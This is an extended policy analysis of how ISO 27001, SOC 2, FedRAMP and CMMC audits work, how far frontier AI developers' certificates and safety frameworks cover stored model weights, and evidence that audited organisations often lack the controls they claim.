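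A hypothetical developer keeps its finished weights in an encrypted store on rented machines and includes the store in the scope of both audits. The table shows how some of the controls might appear. The entries are invented, but the control numbers are from Annex A.

| Annex A control | Entry in the Statement of Applicability | Company's control in the SOC 2 matrix | Evidence an auditor might take |
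|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 Inventory | Needed, because nobody guards a forgotten copy. In place. | Security staff record every copy of the weights and check the register monthly. | The register, compared with storage listings and training logs |
| 5.18 Access rights | Needed to limit insider theft. In place. | Two managers approve each grant of access; security staff remove leavers within a day. | Approvals for a sample of grants; a list of leavers, compared with active accounts |
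| 6.1 Screening | Needed for everyone who can read the weights. In place. | The company completes a background check before granting access. | Dates of checks and grants for a sample of staff |
| 8.11 Data masking | Left out, because the store holds no personal data. | None | The stated reason, and a look at what the store holds |
| 8.12 Data leakage prevention | Needed to slow bulk copying. Not yet in place; due in March. | Software alerts security staff to large outgoing transfers (from March). | The project plan now; later, alert settings and records of how staff responded |
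| 8.24 Cryptography | Needed in case someone steals a disk. In place. | The store encrypts all weights, with keys in separate hardware. | Encryption settings and a list of who can use the keys |

In the SOC 2 report, these controls would appear under the criteria they help to meet. The two-manager rule, for example, would go under the criterion on granting and removing access, where the auditor would also record the test and its result, perhaps "inspected 25 grants; one had a single approver". An ISO auditor might look at much the same records, but would also ask whether the rule follows from the risk assessment and what the company did when it last found a mistake.

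The fifth row shows why it is useful to read more than a control's title. A company can list a control as necessary in its Statement of Applicability before it has finished implementing it. The control in the sixth row protects weights on a stolen disk, but not from someone who has taken over an account that can decrypt them.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from an industry body, gives auditors more specific instructions. It tells them to confirm that independent audits cover the training environment as well as the systems customers use. Before sampling development records, they should obtain a full inventory of models and compare it with training logs and deployment systems. They should also verify that weights and intermediate versions carry digital signatures, which would reveal tampering but not prevent copying. Neither ISO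 27001 nor SOC 2 requires auditors to follow this guidance.

### What an auditor finds in 25 records

Auditors rarely examine every record. Under the rules IAS summarises, an ISO audit report must state that the audit relied on sampling.

Suppose the developer granted access to its weights 500 times in a year, and five of those grants were improper because only one manager had approved them. The auditor draws 25 grants at random. The chance that the first is proper is 495 in 500. If it is, the chance that the second is also proper is 494 in 499, and so on for 25 draws. The chance of drawing no improper grant at all is

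495/500 × 494/499 × … × 471/476 ≈ 0.77.

The auditor therefore has about a 23% chance of finding at least one of the five. More than three times out of four, an auditor who made no mistakes would list no exception for this control in the report.

| Improper grants among 500 | Chance of finding at least one in a sample of 25 | In a sample of 60 | In a sample of 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12% | 45% |
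| 5 | 23% | 47% | 95% |
| 50 | 93% | over 99% | nearly 100% |

If managers have largely stopped following the rule and a tenth of grants are improper, an auditor who checks 25 records will almost certainly find the problem. Customers usually want to know about failures this widespread. But a spy needs only one improper grant, and a sample of 25 would miss a single improper grant 95% of the time.

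For this control, the auditor could easily check all 500 access grants instead of a sample. Grants and approvals are both computer records, so software could compare them, and it should find all five mistakes if the approval records are genuine. A government that relied on these audits could require full checks wherever the data allow them. Auditors would still need to use sampling for things like interviews and site inspections.

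Even a full check covers only access that somebody requested. It would miss an administrator who gave a colleague access by changing the store's settings directly. To catch that, the auditor would have to start from the store's own record of who can read it and check that each person's access was approved.

### What the certificate leaves to the company

Both regimes are good at exposing ordinary neglect. A company that goes through either properly has to work out what it owns, put people in charge of it, and show an outsider that it carries out routines such as removing leavers' accounts. An ISO certifier returns to check what was done about the previous year's problems. A Type 2 report covers months of operation and describes what the auditor tested. For a young developer that has grown quickly, this could be a large improvement, and much of the work overlaps with the basic measures in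 RAND's SL1 and SL2. Both regimes are also flexible enough for a developer to add controls for model weights without waiting for a revised standard.

But the company largely chooses both the scope and the controls, so two developers with ISO 27001 certificates could have very different security. One might put every copy of its weights in scope, including those on research clusters, let 20 people read them, and refuse to accept any substantial risk of insider theft. The other might certify only its customer-facing service, let 300 people read the weights there, and accept the risk that a skilled intruder will get in. Both may have followed the standard correctly. Their SOC 2 reports could differ just as much, although a careful reader would at least see each company's controls in the report.

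Assessors put some limits on this. An ISO audit report must include a conclusion on whether the scope is appropriate, and the 2015 rules expected the people who review these reports to consider the systems that the certified part depends on. A certifier might object if a developer left out the servers that hold the weights for its certified service, but it would have a weaker case for insisting that a separate research cluster be included. A SOC 2 auditor could hardly accept a system with no access restrictions, but would find it much harder to object to 300 people having read access instead of twenty, because the criteria give no number.

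A government could remove much of this discretion while keeping the existing audits. ISO 27001 already lets a company take controls from any source, so a law could require developers to put every system that holds frontier weights in scope and to include a fixed list of controls in the Statement of Applicability. Certifiers would then check those controls along with the ones the company chose. For SOC 2, the law could specify the boundaries of the system and forbid developers from carving out the companies that host their weights. The government would then set the baseline, as the US government already does for cloud services under FedRAMP and for defence contractors.

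## How do FedRAMP and defence contractor audits work?

Cloud companies that sell to US federal agencies and manufacturers that make parts for the US military have to meet a list of security requirements that the government chose. FedRAMP covers the cloud services, and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers the defence contractors. Both lists come, directly or indirectly, from NIST's catalogue SP 800-53. A fixed list can still leave a company with a lot of choice, because many of the catalogue's controls contain blanks to be filled in.

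### How SP 800-53 writes a control

The current revision, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), sorts its controls into 20 families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk management. Each entry begins with a capability the organisation must provide, followed by an explanation, a list of related controls and often some "enhancements", which make the control stricter or more specific. An organisation can't adopt an enhancement without the base control.

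The catalogue has blanks because it must serve every kind of organisation, and a limit that suits a public library would be too lax for a weapons laboratory. The organisation can enter any value in some blanks and must choose from a list of options in others. Once it has filled in a blank, NIST treats the value as part of the control, and the assessor checks the system against the completed statement.

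The control on failed logins, AC-7, has blanks of both kinds. In paraphrase, from the text in SPARTA's *AC-7*, it requires the organisation to:

- limit each user to (*number*) failed logins in a row within (*period*);
- respond automatically when a user exceeds the limit, in one or more of these ways: lock the account for (*period*), lock it until an administrator releases it, delay the next login by (*method*), notify an administrator, or take (*other action*).

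A companion volume, SP 800-53A, gives assessors a procedure for each control. Its purpose, according to NIST (2022), is to verify that controls are in place, meet their objectives and achieve the desired outcomes. For AC-7, the procedure works roughly like this:

1. The assessor confirms that the company has filled in every blank that applies. If nobody ever chose a number of attempts, the company hasn't met the control, even if accounts do lock.
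2. The assessor *examines* documents and records: the access policy, the security plan, the login settings and the logs of failed attempts.
3. The assessor *interviews* administrators and security staff, who may mention that some old system ignores the limit.
4. The assessor *tests* the mechanism, for instance by typing wrong passwords into a trial account until it locks.

Assessors can use some methods more thoroughly than others. In its matching procedures for contractors, NIST lets the customer set the depth and coverage of the assessment. A government would therefore have to ask if it wanted a live test on every system holding model weights, instead of a look at the settings on one of them.

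A baseline can set the values that controls leave blank, as well as select the controls. Suppose one company locks an account after five failed logins in 15 minutes, while another allows 500 in a day and then notifies an administrator. If the baseline leaves the values in AC-7 blank, both companies have to address failed logins, but each chooses its own limit and response, and both could pass an assessment against their own choices. If the baseline sets the limit at five attempts in 15 minutes and requires a lock, the second company fails.

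The catalogue already contains some controls that would suit model weights. Enhancement AC-3(2) requires two people to authorise certain actions and leaves a blank for listing those actions. A government could fill in "copying model weights" and have a two-person rule that assessors already know how to check. None of NIST's three general security baselines includes this enhancement, so an organisation could meet even the high baseline without it. Someone would have to add it through an overlay, which is the approach the draft SL5 standard takes.

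SP 800-53 also allows one system to inherit controls from another. A company that rents space in a data centre can rely on the landlord's guards and locks instead of providing its own, and one assessment of them can cover every tenant. NIST warns that sharing controls in this way can create a single point of failure.

### FedRAMP's older route, from plan to monitoring

Most approved cloud services went through a process known as Rev5, after the fifth revision of SP 800-53. It has the following steps:

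1. **Impact level.** The provider and an agency judge how much harm would follow if someone disclosed, altered or blocked access to the government information in the service. The answer is low, moderate or high, and it determines the baseline.
2. **Security plan.** The provider describes the system, draws its boundary and explains how it meets each control. The plan has 17 appendices, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x*, an article for a company that sells compliance software.
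3. **Assessment.** The provider hires an assessor that FedRAMP recognises, who examines, interviews and tests.
4. **Report.** The assessor writes up which controls fell short and how serious each failure is.
5. **List of open weaknesses.** The provider records what it hasn't fixed, with a plan and a date for each item. The official name is a "plan of action and milestones".
6. **Authorisation.** An official at the agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk. FedRAMP reviews the package and lists the service on a public marketplace, where other agencies can find it and reuse the evidence.
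7. **Continuous monitoring.** The provider scans for known flaws every month, updates the list of weaknesses and brings the assessor back every year.

The impact level depends on the government information the service handles, so it could badly understate how much protection the model needs. If an agency used a frontier model only to draft press releases, the service might rate as low impact, but the model's weights would be just as valuable to a thief as if the agency used it for sensitive work.

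A service can also receive authorisation with known weaknesses, provided someone has listed them in a plan with deadlines for fixing them and an official has accepted the risk. Those deadlines seem to have been loosely enforced. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* announces that a list of "accepted weaknesses" will replace these plans, because providers mostly used the plans to accept weaknesses for long periods.

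Each agency has to decide for itself whether to accept the risk, so a FedRAMP authorisation never meant that the whole federal government had accepted it. According to the same page, far too many people inside and outside government thought it did, which is one reason FedRAMP now calls its approval a "certification".

### Automated evidence under FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP (2025) described itself as a programme in crisis by the autumn of 2024, with final authorisations under the older process taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two. Just over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years, about 27 a year.

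In response, FedRAMP announced a new route called 20x in March 2025. It replaces much of the written description with Key Security Indicators, which are statements about security that software can check repeatedly. In the first pilot, each provider had to submit a status for every check (true, false or partial) with supporting evidence. FedRAMP also required an assessor to summarise how they had examined it.

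The requirements have since become stricter. For Class C, the new equivalent of moderate impact, FedRAMP (2026) requires at least two automated methods for checking each indicator. If an indicator concerned multifactor authentication, for example, one program might read the login settings every hour while another tried to sign in with only a password. The provider must have verified the whole package within the previous seven days. A recognised assessor must have completed an independent assessment within the previous three months, or refreshed one up to nine months old by reviewing what has changed.

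This kind of evidence largely avoids the sampling problem described earlier, and a program can catch an improper grant of access on the day it happens. Running the software every hour also makes it harder to tidy up a system just for an auditor's visit.

But the provider writes the checks, and a program that looks for unencrypted weights on every machine in the company's register can return "true" for years while a forgotten copy sits on a machine outside the register. The assessor therefore has to judge whether the program looks in the right places, which takes more engineering skill than reading a policy. Also, under the rules, providers "should" apply all the indicators to everything within the assessment's scope, but they "must" use the two automated methods.

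The pilots were small. FedRAMP's *Timeline* reports 12 initial approvals from 26 submissions in the low-impact pilot, and then 8 from 14 in the moderate-impact pilot, with more approvals to follow in both. The remaining applicants had not necessarily failed. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, the programme had reviewed only 13 of the 26 low-impact packages by the end of the first phase, because demand was higher than it expected and a government shutdown then interrupted the work.

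The final rules came out in June 2026, and the route is now open to any cloud provider, except at the highest level.

| New class | Older equivalent | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | "FedRAMP Ready", a preliminary status | Open since 3 August; 11 certifications by 10 November |
| B | Low impact | Open since 31 August |
| C | Moderate impact | Open since 31 August; first certification under the full rules on 29 October |
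| D | High impact | Older route only; 20x pilot planned for between October 2026 and March 2027 |

The first full Class C certification went to the business products of Perplexity, an AI search company, according to Fitzgerald. Class A is a temporary entry route for providers that have had a SOC 2 Type 2 report, or an equivalent, within the past 12 months.

FedRAMP will stop accepting new applications under the older route on 11 June 2027 (*Propelling Change*, 2026), and existing certifications will last until at least the end of 2028. The Class D pilot is at the stage of proposed requirements, which FedRAMP published in October. If the pilot runs late, there could be a period when nobody can newly apply for the class that would come closest to suiting frontier model weights.

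The 2026 rules also remove most of the values that FedRAMP used to fill in for the SP 800-53 baselines. FedRAMP now expects each provider to choose its own, arguing that providers had been picking the most lenient value allowed and should compete on quality instead.

This may work for an office application whose customers read the security record and can switch providers. It seems much less promising for model weights, because the people harmed by a theft would mostly not be the developer's customers. A regulator that borrowed FedRAMP's process for frontier developers would probably want to restore the fixed values.

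### CMMC's three levels

CMMC is closer to the problem of guarding model weights, because it is meant to stop outsiders from obtaining information that companies hold on their own systems. It covers routine contract information and "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive material, such as technical drawings, that isn't classified. Before CMMC, the defence department relied on contractors to vouch for their own security, and some did so falsely.

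| Level | Requirements | Who assesses | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic ones | The contractor | All or nothing |
| 2 | 110 from SP 800-171 | The contractor or an accredited private firm, depending on the contract | 110, minus 1, 3 or 5 points for most gaps |
| 3 | 24 from SP 800-172, on top of the 110 | The defence department | One point each |

SP 800-171 is NIST's list of security requirements for companies that hold government information on their own systems. It has 110 requirements in 14 families, according to the DoD CIO's slides, *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards*. CMMC uses Revision 2, in which many requirements are shorter than their counterparts in SP 800-53. The full requirement on failed logins, as quoted by McDermott Will & Emery, is: "Limit unsuccessful logon attempts." It has no blank to fill in with a specific limit, so the contractor decides what counts as a limit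 and the assessor checks that the contractor has applied one.

An assessor marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, and doesn't accept a draft policy as evidence. Under eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, a requirement can count as met despite a temporary deficiency, if the contractor has a plan to fix it and can show progress, or despite a permanent exception that the contractor's security plan describes. A contractor with the full 110 points may therefore have some known gaps.

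The deductions depend on how much damage a gap could do:

- 42 requirements cost five points each, because a gap could let an intruder exploit the network seriously or carry off the protected information.
- 14 cost three points, because the effect would be specific and confined.
- 51 cost one point, because the effect would be limited or indirect.
- Two, on multifactor authentication and encryption, cost three or five points, depending on how much the contractor has done.
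- The security plan carries no points, but without one the assessor can't complete the assessment at all.

A contractor that had written a security plan and done nothing else would score 110 − 313, or −203.

### How a contractor with 95 points can fail

Suppose an assessor finds seven gaps. The contractor doesn't control remote access sessions, which costs five points. It gives staff more access than their jobs need and sends some files unencrypted, at three points each. It also has four one-point gaps: no limit on failed logins, no separation of duties, no automatic screen lock and no rule against reusing passwords. The score is

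110 − (1 × 5 + 2 × 3 + 4 × 1) = 110 − 15 = 95.

A contractor with gaps can obtain a conditional certificate if it scores at least 88 points, which is 80% of the maximum. It then has 180 days to close the gaps, according to Strike Graph, a compliance software company. With 95 points, this contractor seems to qualify with 7 points to spare.

It still fails because a contractor can't defer any requirement worth more than one point, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the rule on deferrals. The only exception is encryption that is in use but hasn't passed the government's validation tests, which carries a three-point deduction. So the contractor has to fix the remote access, the excessive permissions and the unencrypted files before it can receive even a conditional certificate. Fixing them would raise its score to 106, and it could then defer the other four gaps.

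| Gaps | Score | Best available result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | Full certificate |
| Four worth 1 point | 106 | Conditional certificate |
| Four worth 1 point, plus unvalidated encryption | 103 | Conditional certificate |
| One worth 5, two worth 3 and four worth 1 | 95 | Fail |
| Twenty-two worth 1 point | 88 | Conditional certificate |
| Twenty-three worth 1 point | 87 | Fail |

The conditional results assume that none of the gaps involves the few controls that contractors can never defer, such as those on connections to outside systems and on escorting visitors. A contractor with 22 small gaps can pass, while one with seven gaps and a higher score fails if one of them involves such a control. This design is sensible because it stops a company from offsetting a serious weakness with many well-written policies.

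The point values would need revision before anyone used them to assess the security of model weights. Separation of duties is meant to stop one dishonest employee from doing serious damage alone, but a contractor without it loses only one point and can put it off for six months. For weights that a single employee could copy, it would belong among the five-point requirements.

### Level 3 and the roll-out

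NIST wrote SP 800-172 to defend against "advanced persistent threats", meaning attackers with the skill and resources to keep trying for years. The defence department selected 24 of the 35 requirements in SP 800-172 for Level 3, including a 24-hour security operations centre and regular searches for intruders who may already be inside. Government staff carry out the Level 3 assessment, which a contractor can't begin until it has the maximum score at Level 2.

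The two-person rule is missing here too, because the department did not select SP 800-172's requirement for dual authorisation of critical operations.

Level 3 also drops the weighted scoring and makes each requirement worth one point. Strike Graph gives the same 80% threshold for a conditional certificate. A contractor could therefore qualify by meeting 20 of the 24 requirements, leaving up to four of its defences against the most capable attackers unfinished for six months, though it can't defer the requirements the rule treats as critical.

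The department is introducing CMMC in four phases over three years (Federal Register, 2024). A second rule added CMMC requirements to defence contracts from 10 November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The first phase relied mainly on self-assessments. Under the rule's schedule, the second phase began on 10 November 2026 and requires certificates from private assessors for many Level 2 contracts. Level 3 requirements follow in November 2027, and the programme applies in full a year later. There is therefore little experience yet of Level 3 as a routine condition of winning contracts, although it is the part of CMMC most relevant to frontier developers.

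### What a fixed list gains, and what it costs

The main benefit is that results are roughly comparable across companies. Any contractor that lacks multifactor authentication entirely loses five points and can't argue that its own risk assessment made the safeguard unnecessary. Contractors that assess themselves also have to enter the score, the date and any deferred items in a government database, so an official can compare hundreds of companies without reading their reports, which ISO 27001 certificates don't allow.

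FedRAMP's public marketplace now shows whether a service is under a corrective action plan and keeps a history of its certification. It also lists the outside services that each product depends on and identifies those without a FedRAMP certification. With SOC 2, by contrast, a reader has to look for carved-out subcontractors in a restricted report.

Neither programme would automatically cover the systems that hold frontier model weights. FedRAMP assesses cloud services that agencies use, and CMMC assesses systems that hold the defence department's information. A research cluster that serves no agency and holds none of that information falls outside both, so a law extending either programme to frontier developers would have to define which systems it covers.

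Fixed lists of controls also go out of date. CMMC still tests contractors against the 2020 revision of SP 800-171, although NIST issued a new one in 2024, because the regulation names the edition and the department has to amend the regulation to adopt the new one. A four-year-old password rule is probably still good, but a list of protections for AI chips that old would omit most of the important ones.

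Fitzgerald puts the older FedRAMP process at 12 to 18 months or more, even for large companies. Management caused part of the delay. By June 2025, FedRAMP had cut the time from submission to authorisation to 30 days or less without waiting for 20x to replace the old rules, and it completed 144 authorisations that financial year (FedRAMP, 2025). Those 30 days don't include writing the plan, fixing the gaps or undergoing the assessment, all of which a frontier developer would have to do before submitting.

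Cost is less of an obstacle. The defence department has estimated that a Level 2 certification costs a small contractor about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000. These figures exclude the safeguards themselves, which contractors were already supposed to have. The department's Level 3 estimate includes the safeguards, and for a larger company it was about $21 million to set them up and $4 million a year to run them. That would be prohibitive for many suppliers of aircraft parts. For a developer with revenue above $500 million, the threshold in the American state laws, the initial cost would be at most about 4% of a year's revenue. It is roughly a quarter of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

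## What do frontier developers' existing certificates cover?

Most of the large American developers hold some of these certificates and authorisations, or sell their models through a cloud provider that does. The published scopes for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google list products and services for customers, but not the companies' own training clusters, research networks or stores of model weights.

### Certificates from private auditors

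OpenAI publishes the most detail. Its *Product compliance status* (2026) covers eight products for businesses, schools and developers, including its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. Six are in scope for SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701, a related privacy standard. The other two are in scope for two of the three. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the latest SOC 2 report covers the year to 30 June 2026, whereas the 2025 report covered only six months.

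Elsewhere, OpenAI describes an audit of the "infrastructure supporting" these products. This infrastructure could include systems that research staff also use, such as the login system. Outsiders can't tell from the phrase whether it includes the machines that train the models.

Anthropic has an ISO 27001 certificate, SOC 2 reports and a certificate for ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. It lists them for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API. A state certificate gives more detail about scope. According to the description of Claude in the Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), all API processing takes place within a "production environment" that a SOC 2 Type 2 audit has assessed. The machines in that environment hold the model weights, so the auditor has probably tested controls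 around at least some copies of them. The description doesn't cover copies stored elsewhere.

Google Cloud (2026) lists well over a hundred services in the scope of its ISO 27001 certificate and SOC reports, including the Gemini app and the computers and storage it rents to customers. The list has no entry for developing Google's own models. Google may well train Gemini on infrastructure that shares many of the audited controls, but the list doesn't show this. Even for the listed services, an ISO 27001 certificate is a limited claim. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2024) for Google disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance" of the company, citing the limits of sampling.

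xAI discloses much less. Its page of answers for developers, *Security*, describes the company as SOC 2 Type 2 compliant and offers further information only to customers who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. The company's website now also uses the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Trust & Security* describes encryption, guards at data centres and a yearly outside penetration test, which is a commissioned attempt to break in, but it names no certificate. The test covers "the production application". Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) adds a questionnaire about Grok, xAI's model, which is a form of self-attestation.

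The ISO 27001 certificate that Meta advertises to business customers covers Horizon managed services, which companies use to manage virtual reality headsets. A reader who saw only "Meta is ISO 27001 certified" could easily assume that the certificate covered Meta's AI models.

### FedRAMP authorises the host

Anthropic's *Claude for government* explains that FedRAMP certifies cloud services, whereas AI models are "software components, not cloud services". An authorisation therefore applies to the service that runs the model. Claude for Government runs in an environment that belongs to the software company Palantir, and the FedRAMP marketplace lists it under Palantir's name.

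The table combines Anthropic's account with entries in the FedRAMP marketplace and announcements by OpenAI (2026) and Google.

| Developer | Service | FedRAMP position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | Moderate, through 20x, since April |
| Anthropic | Claude for Government | High, inside Palantir's environment |
| Anthropic | Claude Enterprise | None yet; seeking Moderate through 20x |
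| Anthropic | Its own API | None |
| Google | Gemini for Government | One authorisation, through 20x |
| Google | Gemini in Workspace, its office software | High |
| Amazon | Bedrock in its GovCloud region, which offers Claude | High |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Government Community Cloud-High | Three agency authorisations, through the older route |
| xAI | Grok for Government | No authorisation yet; seeking High |

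Washington Technology's *AWS GovCloud gets high-level security approvals for Anthropic and Meta AI models* (2025) reported that Meta's models also reached government through Amazon's cloud. The US Department of Agriculture is sponsoring xAI for FedRAMP High authorization. FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization* reports that this requires more than 400 controls and cites an estimate that the process could take a couple of years.

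Some of these services are separate from the ones most customers use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes distinct versions of the company's products that began with fewer features. An agency can rely on the authorisation for the version it uses, but shouldn't assume that the authorisation covers the ordinary version.

FedRAMP also set conditions specifically for AI services in August 2025, when it began to prioritise chatbots for federal workers. To qualify, a provider had to guarantee that any "model information from training on customer data" would stay in the customer's environment unless the customer agreed otherwise. This protected what a model learns from an agency's files, but FedRAMP (2025) set no condition about theft of the developer's own weights.

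### How a clean report can leave out most of the weights

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days and saves a snapshot of the weights every six hours, so that a hardware failure doesn't ruin the run. It deletes all but 40 of the 360 snapshots and keeps those on storage attached to the training cluster. It copies the finished model to two research clusters for experiments and to the servers that handle customers' requests.

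The company's SOC 2 report describes the system as the API and the business chat product. The auditor tests who can read customers' prompts, whether the company deletes them on time, and who can log in to the machines that process them. Management has a legitimate reason to exclude the training storage and the research clusters, because they never receive customers' prompts. The auditor correctly gives a clean opinion, but it doesn't cover the 40 snapshots of the weights or the two research copies. The last few snapshots would be nearly as useful as the finished model to a thief who could do the final stage of training.

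The copies of a model's weights can also have very different protection. Amazon offers Claude in its FedRAMP High government region and in regions for secret and top secret work. If the developer kept the same weights on a research cluster with weaker controls, a thief would target that cluster, and Amazon's stronger controls wouldn't help.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that audits should examine the whole organisation, including its information security and the models it uses only internally. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part and draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, a company could secure its product well, with strict access rules for customers' files, while hundreds of employees could copy trade secrets such as training code, research results and unreleased weights.

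Customer demand explains the mismatch. Customers ask for a SOC 2 report to find out what will happen to their own data. They have much less reason to ask about weights, because a thief could copy them without touching any customer's data.

Developers have a strong reason to protect their model weights even if no customer asks them to, and they may protect them better than anything else. Product audits also provide some evidence about the rest of the company, because product and research staff often share the same background checks, laptops and login system. But outsiders have neither a published audit scope that includes the research side nor a test result from it.

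Non-public documents might fill part of this gap. OpenAI's portal lists its Statement of Applicability, and its SOC 2 report should describe the system's boundaries in far more detail than a table of products. Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic offers a third-party attestation against NIST's newer edition of SP 800-171. The attestation is only for Claude Enterprise, and Anthropic warns that it isn't a CMMC certification. A regulator that obtained these documents could find out what the auditors examined. If the auditors left out a research cluster, the regulator would still have to ask the developer how it protects the weights there.

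### What Anthropic promises about its weights

Developers' safety frameworks address the protection of model weights more directly than their certificates do. Anthropic's framework is the most useful example because the company has said which attackers its protections should stop from stealing weights.

In May 2025, Anthropic put its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards into effect with the release of Claude Opus 4. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the standards are meant to make the model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and to protect its weights from theft. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own category and is distinct from RAND's similarly named SL3. Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that one of the measures limits outbound network traffic so that nobody can steal the full weights quickly. RAND's experts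 disagreed about this kind of cap.

The security standard came from an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sorted attackers into two groups:

- **In scope:** politically motivated hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.
- **Out of scope:** state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

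This is close to RAND's SL3. Anthropic left out the strongest attackers on the grounds that a model at this level shouldn't add much to the harm they could already do. That is reasonable for misuse, but a state might also want the weights to save the cost of training or to help its own AI companies catch up.

Anthropic narrowed the scope further in May 2025, days before it released Claude Opus 4, by excluding sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. This was a significant weakening, because bribing or threatening an employee with access is one of the most obvious ways to get the weights. The company may have recognised that it couldn't yet stop such a person. If so, the change meant that an auditor checking compliance had no reason to treat that inability as a failure.

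The policy also called for alignment with outside guidance "where appropriate", and named RAND's report, SP 800-53 and SOC 2. An assessor would have to find out which parts Anthropic considered appropriate. *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), part of a review by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, credits the standard with clearly defining the attackers it covers. It also lists requirements for threat modelling, access controls, monitoring, audits, and documented compliance when another company hosts the model.

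### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic (2026) replaced this structure in February with version 3.0, which it said aimed to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The policy has changed several times since. Before version 3.0, the ASL-3 security standard had its own section. The main sections of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, cover industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance, and an appendix contains notes on the ASLs.

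The change probably makes the policy harder to audit in one respect, because a roadmap is a less stable thing for an assessor to check against than a fixed standard for a given class of model. It probably also makes auditing easier in another, because version 3.4 has a section on external review of the risk reports, including how Anthropic selects reviewers and what access they receive. That could let outsiders see more than before, depending on how much of the review deals with security.

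The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, took a similarly mixed view of version 3.0 in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It welcomed the roadmap and risk reports but pointed out that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but thought admitting constraints was better than leaving in place promises that Anthropic wouldn't keep.

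Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53, and it covers how the company protects model weights. This framework matters more for enforcement than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary. An assessor would need to compare the two and note any protection that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Outside scores, and the missing audit

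*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one by then. The twelve included Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada, but no company from China or the European Union. Companies without a published framework may still have good security.

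*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

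The closest result to a security score is the one for "risk treatment", where the median was 21%. But this category combines protection against theft with safeguards against misuse and methods for showing that a model is safe, so it doesn't measure weight security. The scores also reflect only whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it, so a developer with excellent defences could score badly if it keeps them secret.

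The wording of the frameworks is more relevant to an auditor. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, including pausing development, and that some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on the role of internal audit.

No frontier developer appears to have published an outside audit of how well it protects its weights across training, research and deployment, though such audits may exist privately. Brundage and colleagues observe that when developers give assessors access to non-public information, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A government could start by asking each developer to list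 every system that holds frontier weights and to name the latest outside audit, if any, that covered each one.

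## Do organisations that pass have the controls they claim?

Organisations often lack the security controls they claim, judging by three American studies of defence contractors, health care bodies and online shops that should already have met a security standard. Outsiders checked them and found serious gaps in all three groups. None of the studies tested ISO 27001 or SOC 2 audits directly. They mostly cover organisations that vouched for themselves or underwent a cheap automated check.

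### Contractors nobody had inspected

Before CMMC, the defence department largely took contractors' word that they were protecting sensitive information as SP 800-171 required. In 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to check. The inspector general published the results in *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019).

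The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17, mostly because the contract had expired or the contractor didn't keep such information on its own systems, and added one that they had criticised the year before. One of the remaining ten used government equipment, so they tested security controls at nine. All nine had weaknesses:

- Seven did not consistently use multifactor authentication. The detailed findings describe gaps at all nine, one of which fixed the problem during the audit.
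- Seven did not enforce strong passwords.
- Six took too long to fix known vulnerabilities.
- Six did not protect information on removable media, such as USB sticks.
- Three did not match people's access to their duties.
- Three did not properly generate and review records of activity on their systems.
- Two had inadequate physical security.

Almost any company will fall short somewhere on a list of 110 requirements, so the kinds of weaknesses the nine contractors had are more informative than the fact that all of them had some. Missing multifactor authentication now carries CMMC's heaviest penalty, and poor access control and logging would be serious at a company protecting model weights. One contractor gave every user the same access. After the earlier criticism, another installed a tool for recording activity but configured only 18 of the more than 200 machines on its network to use it.

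Some contractors had good rules but didn't follow them, which an assessor who read only the policies would have missed. One required its staff to fix high-severity vulnerabilities within 48 hours, but scans showed that five stayed open from August to December 2018.

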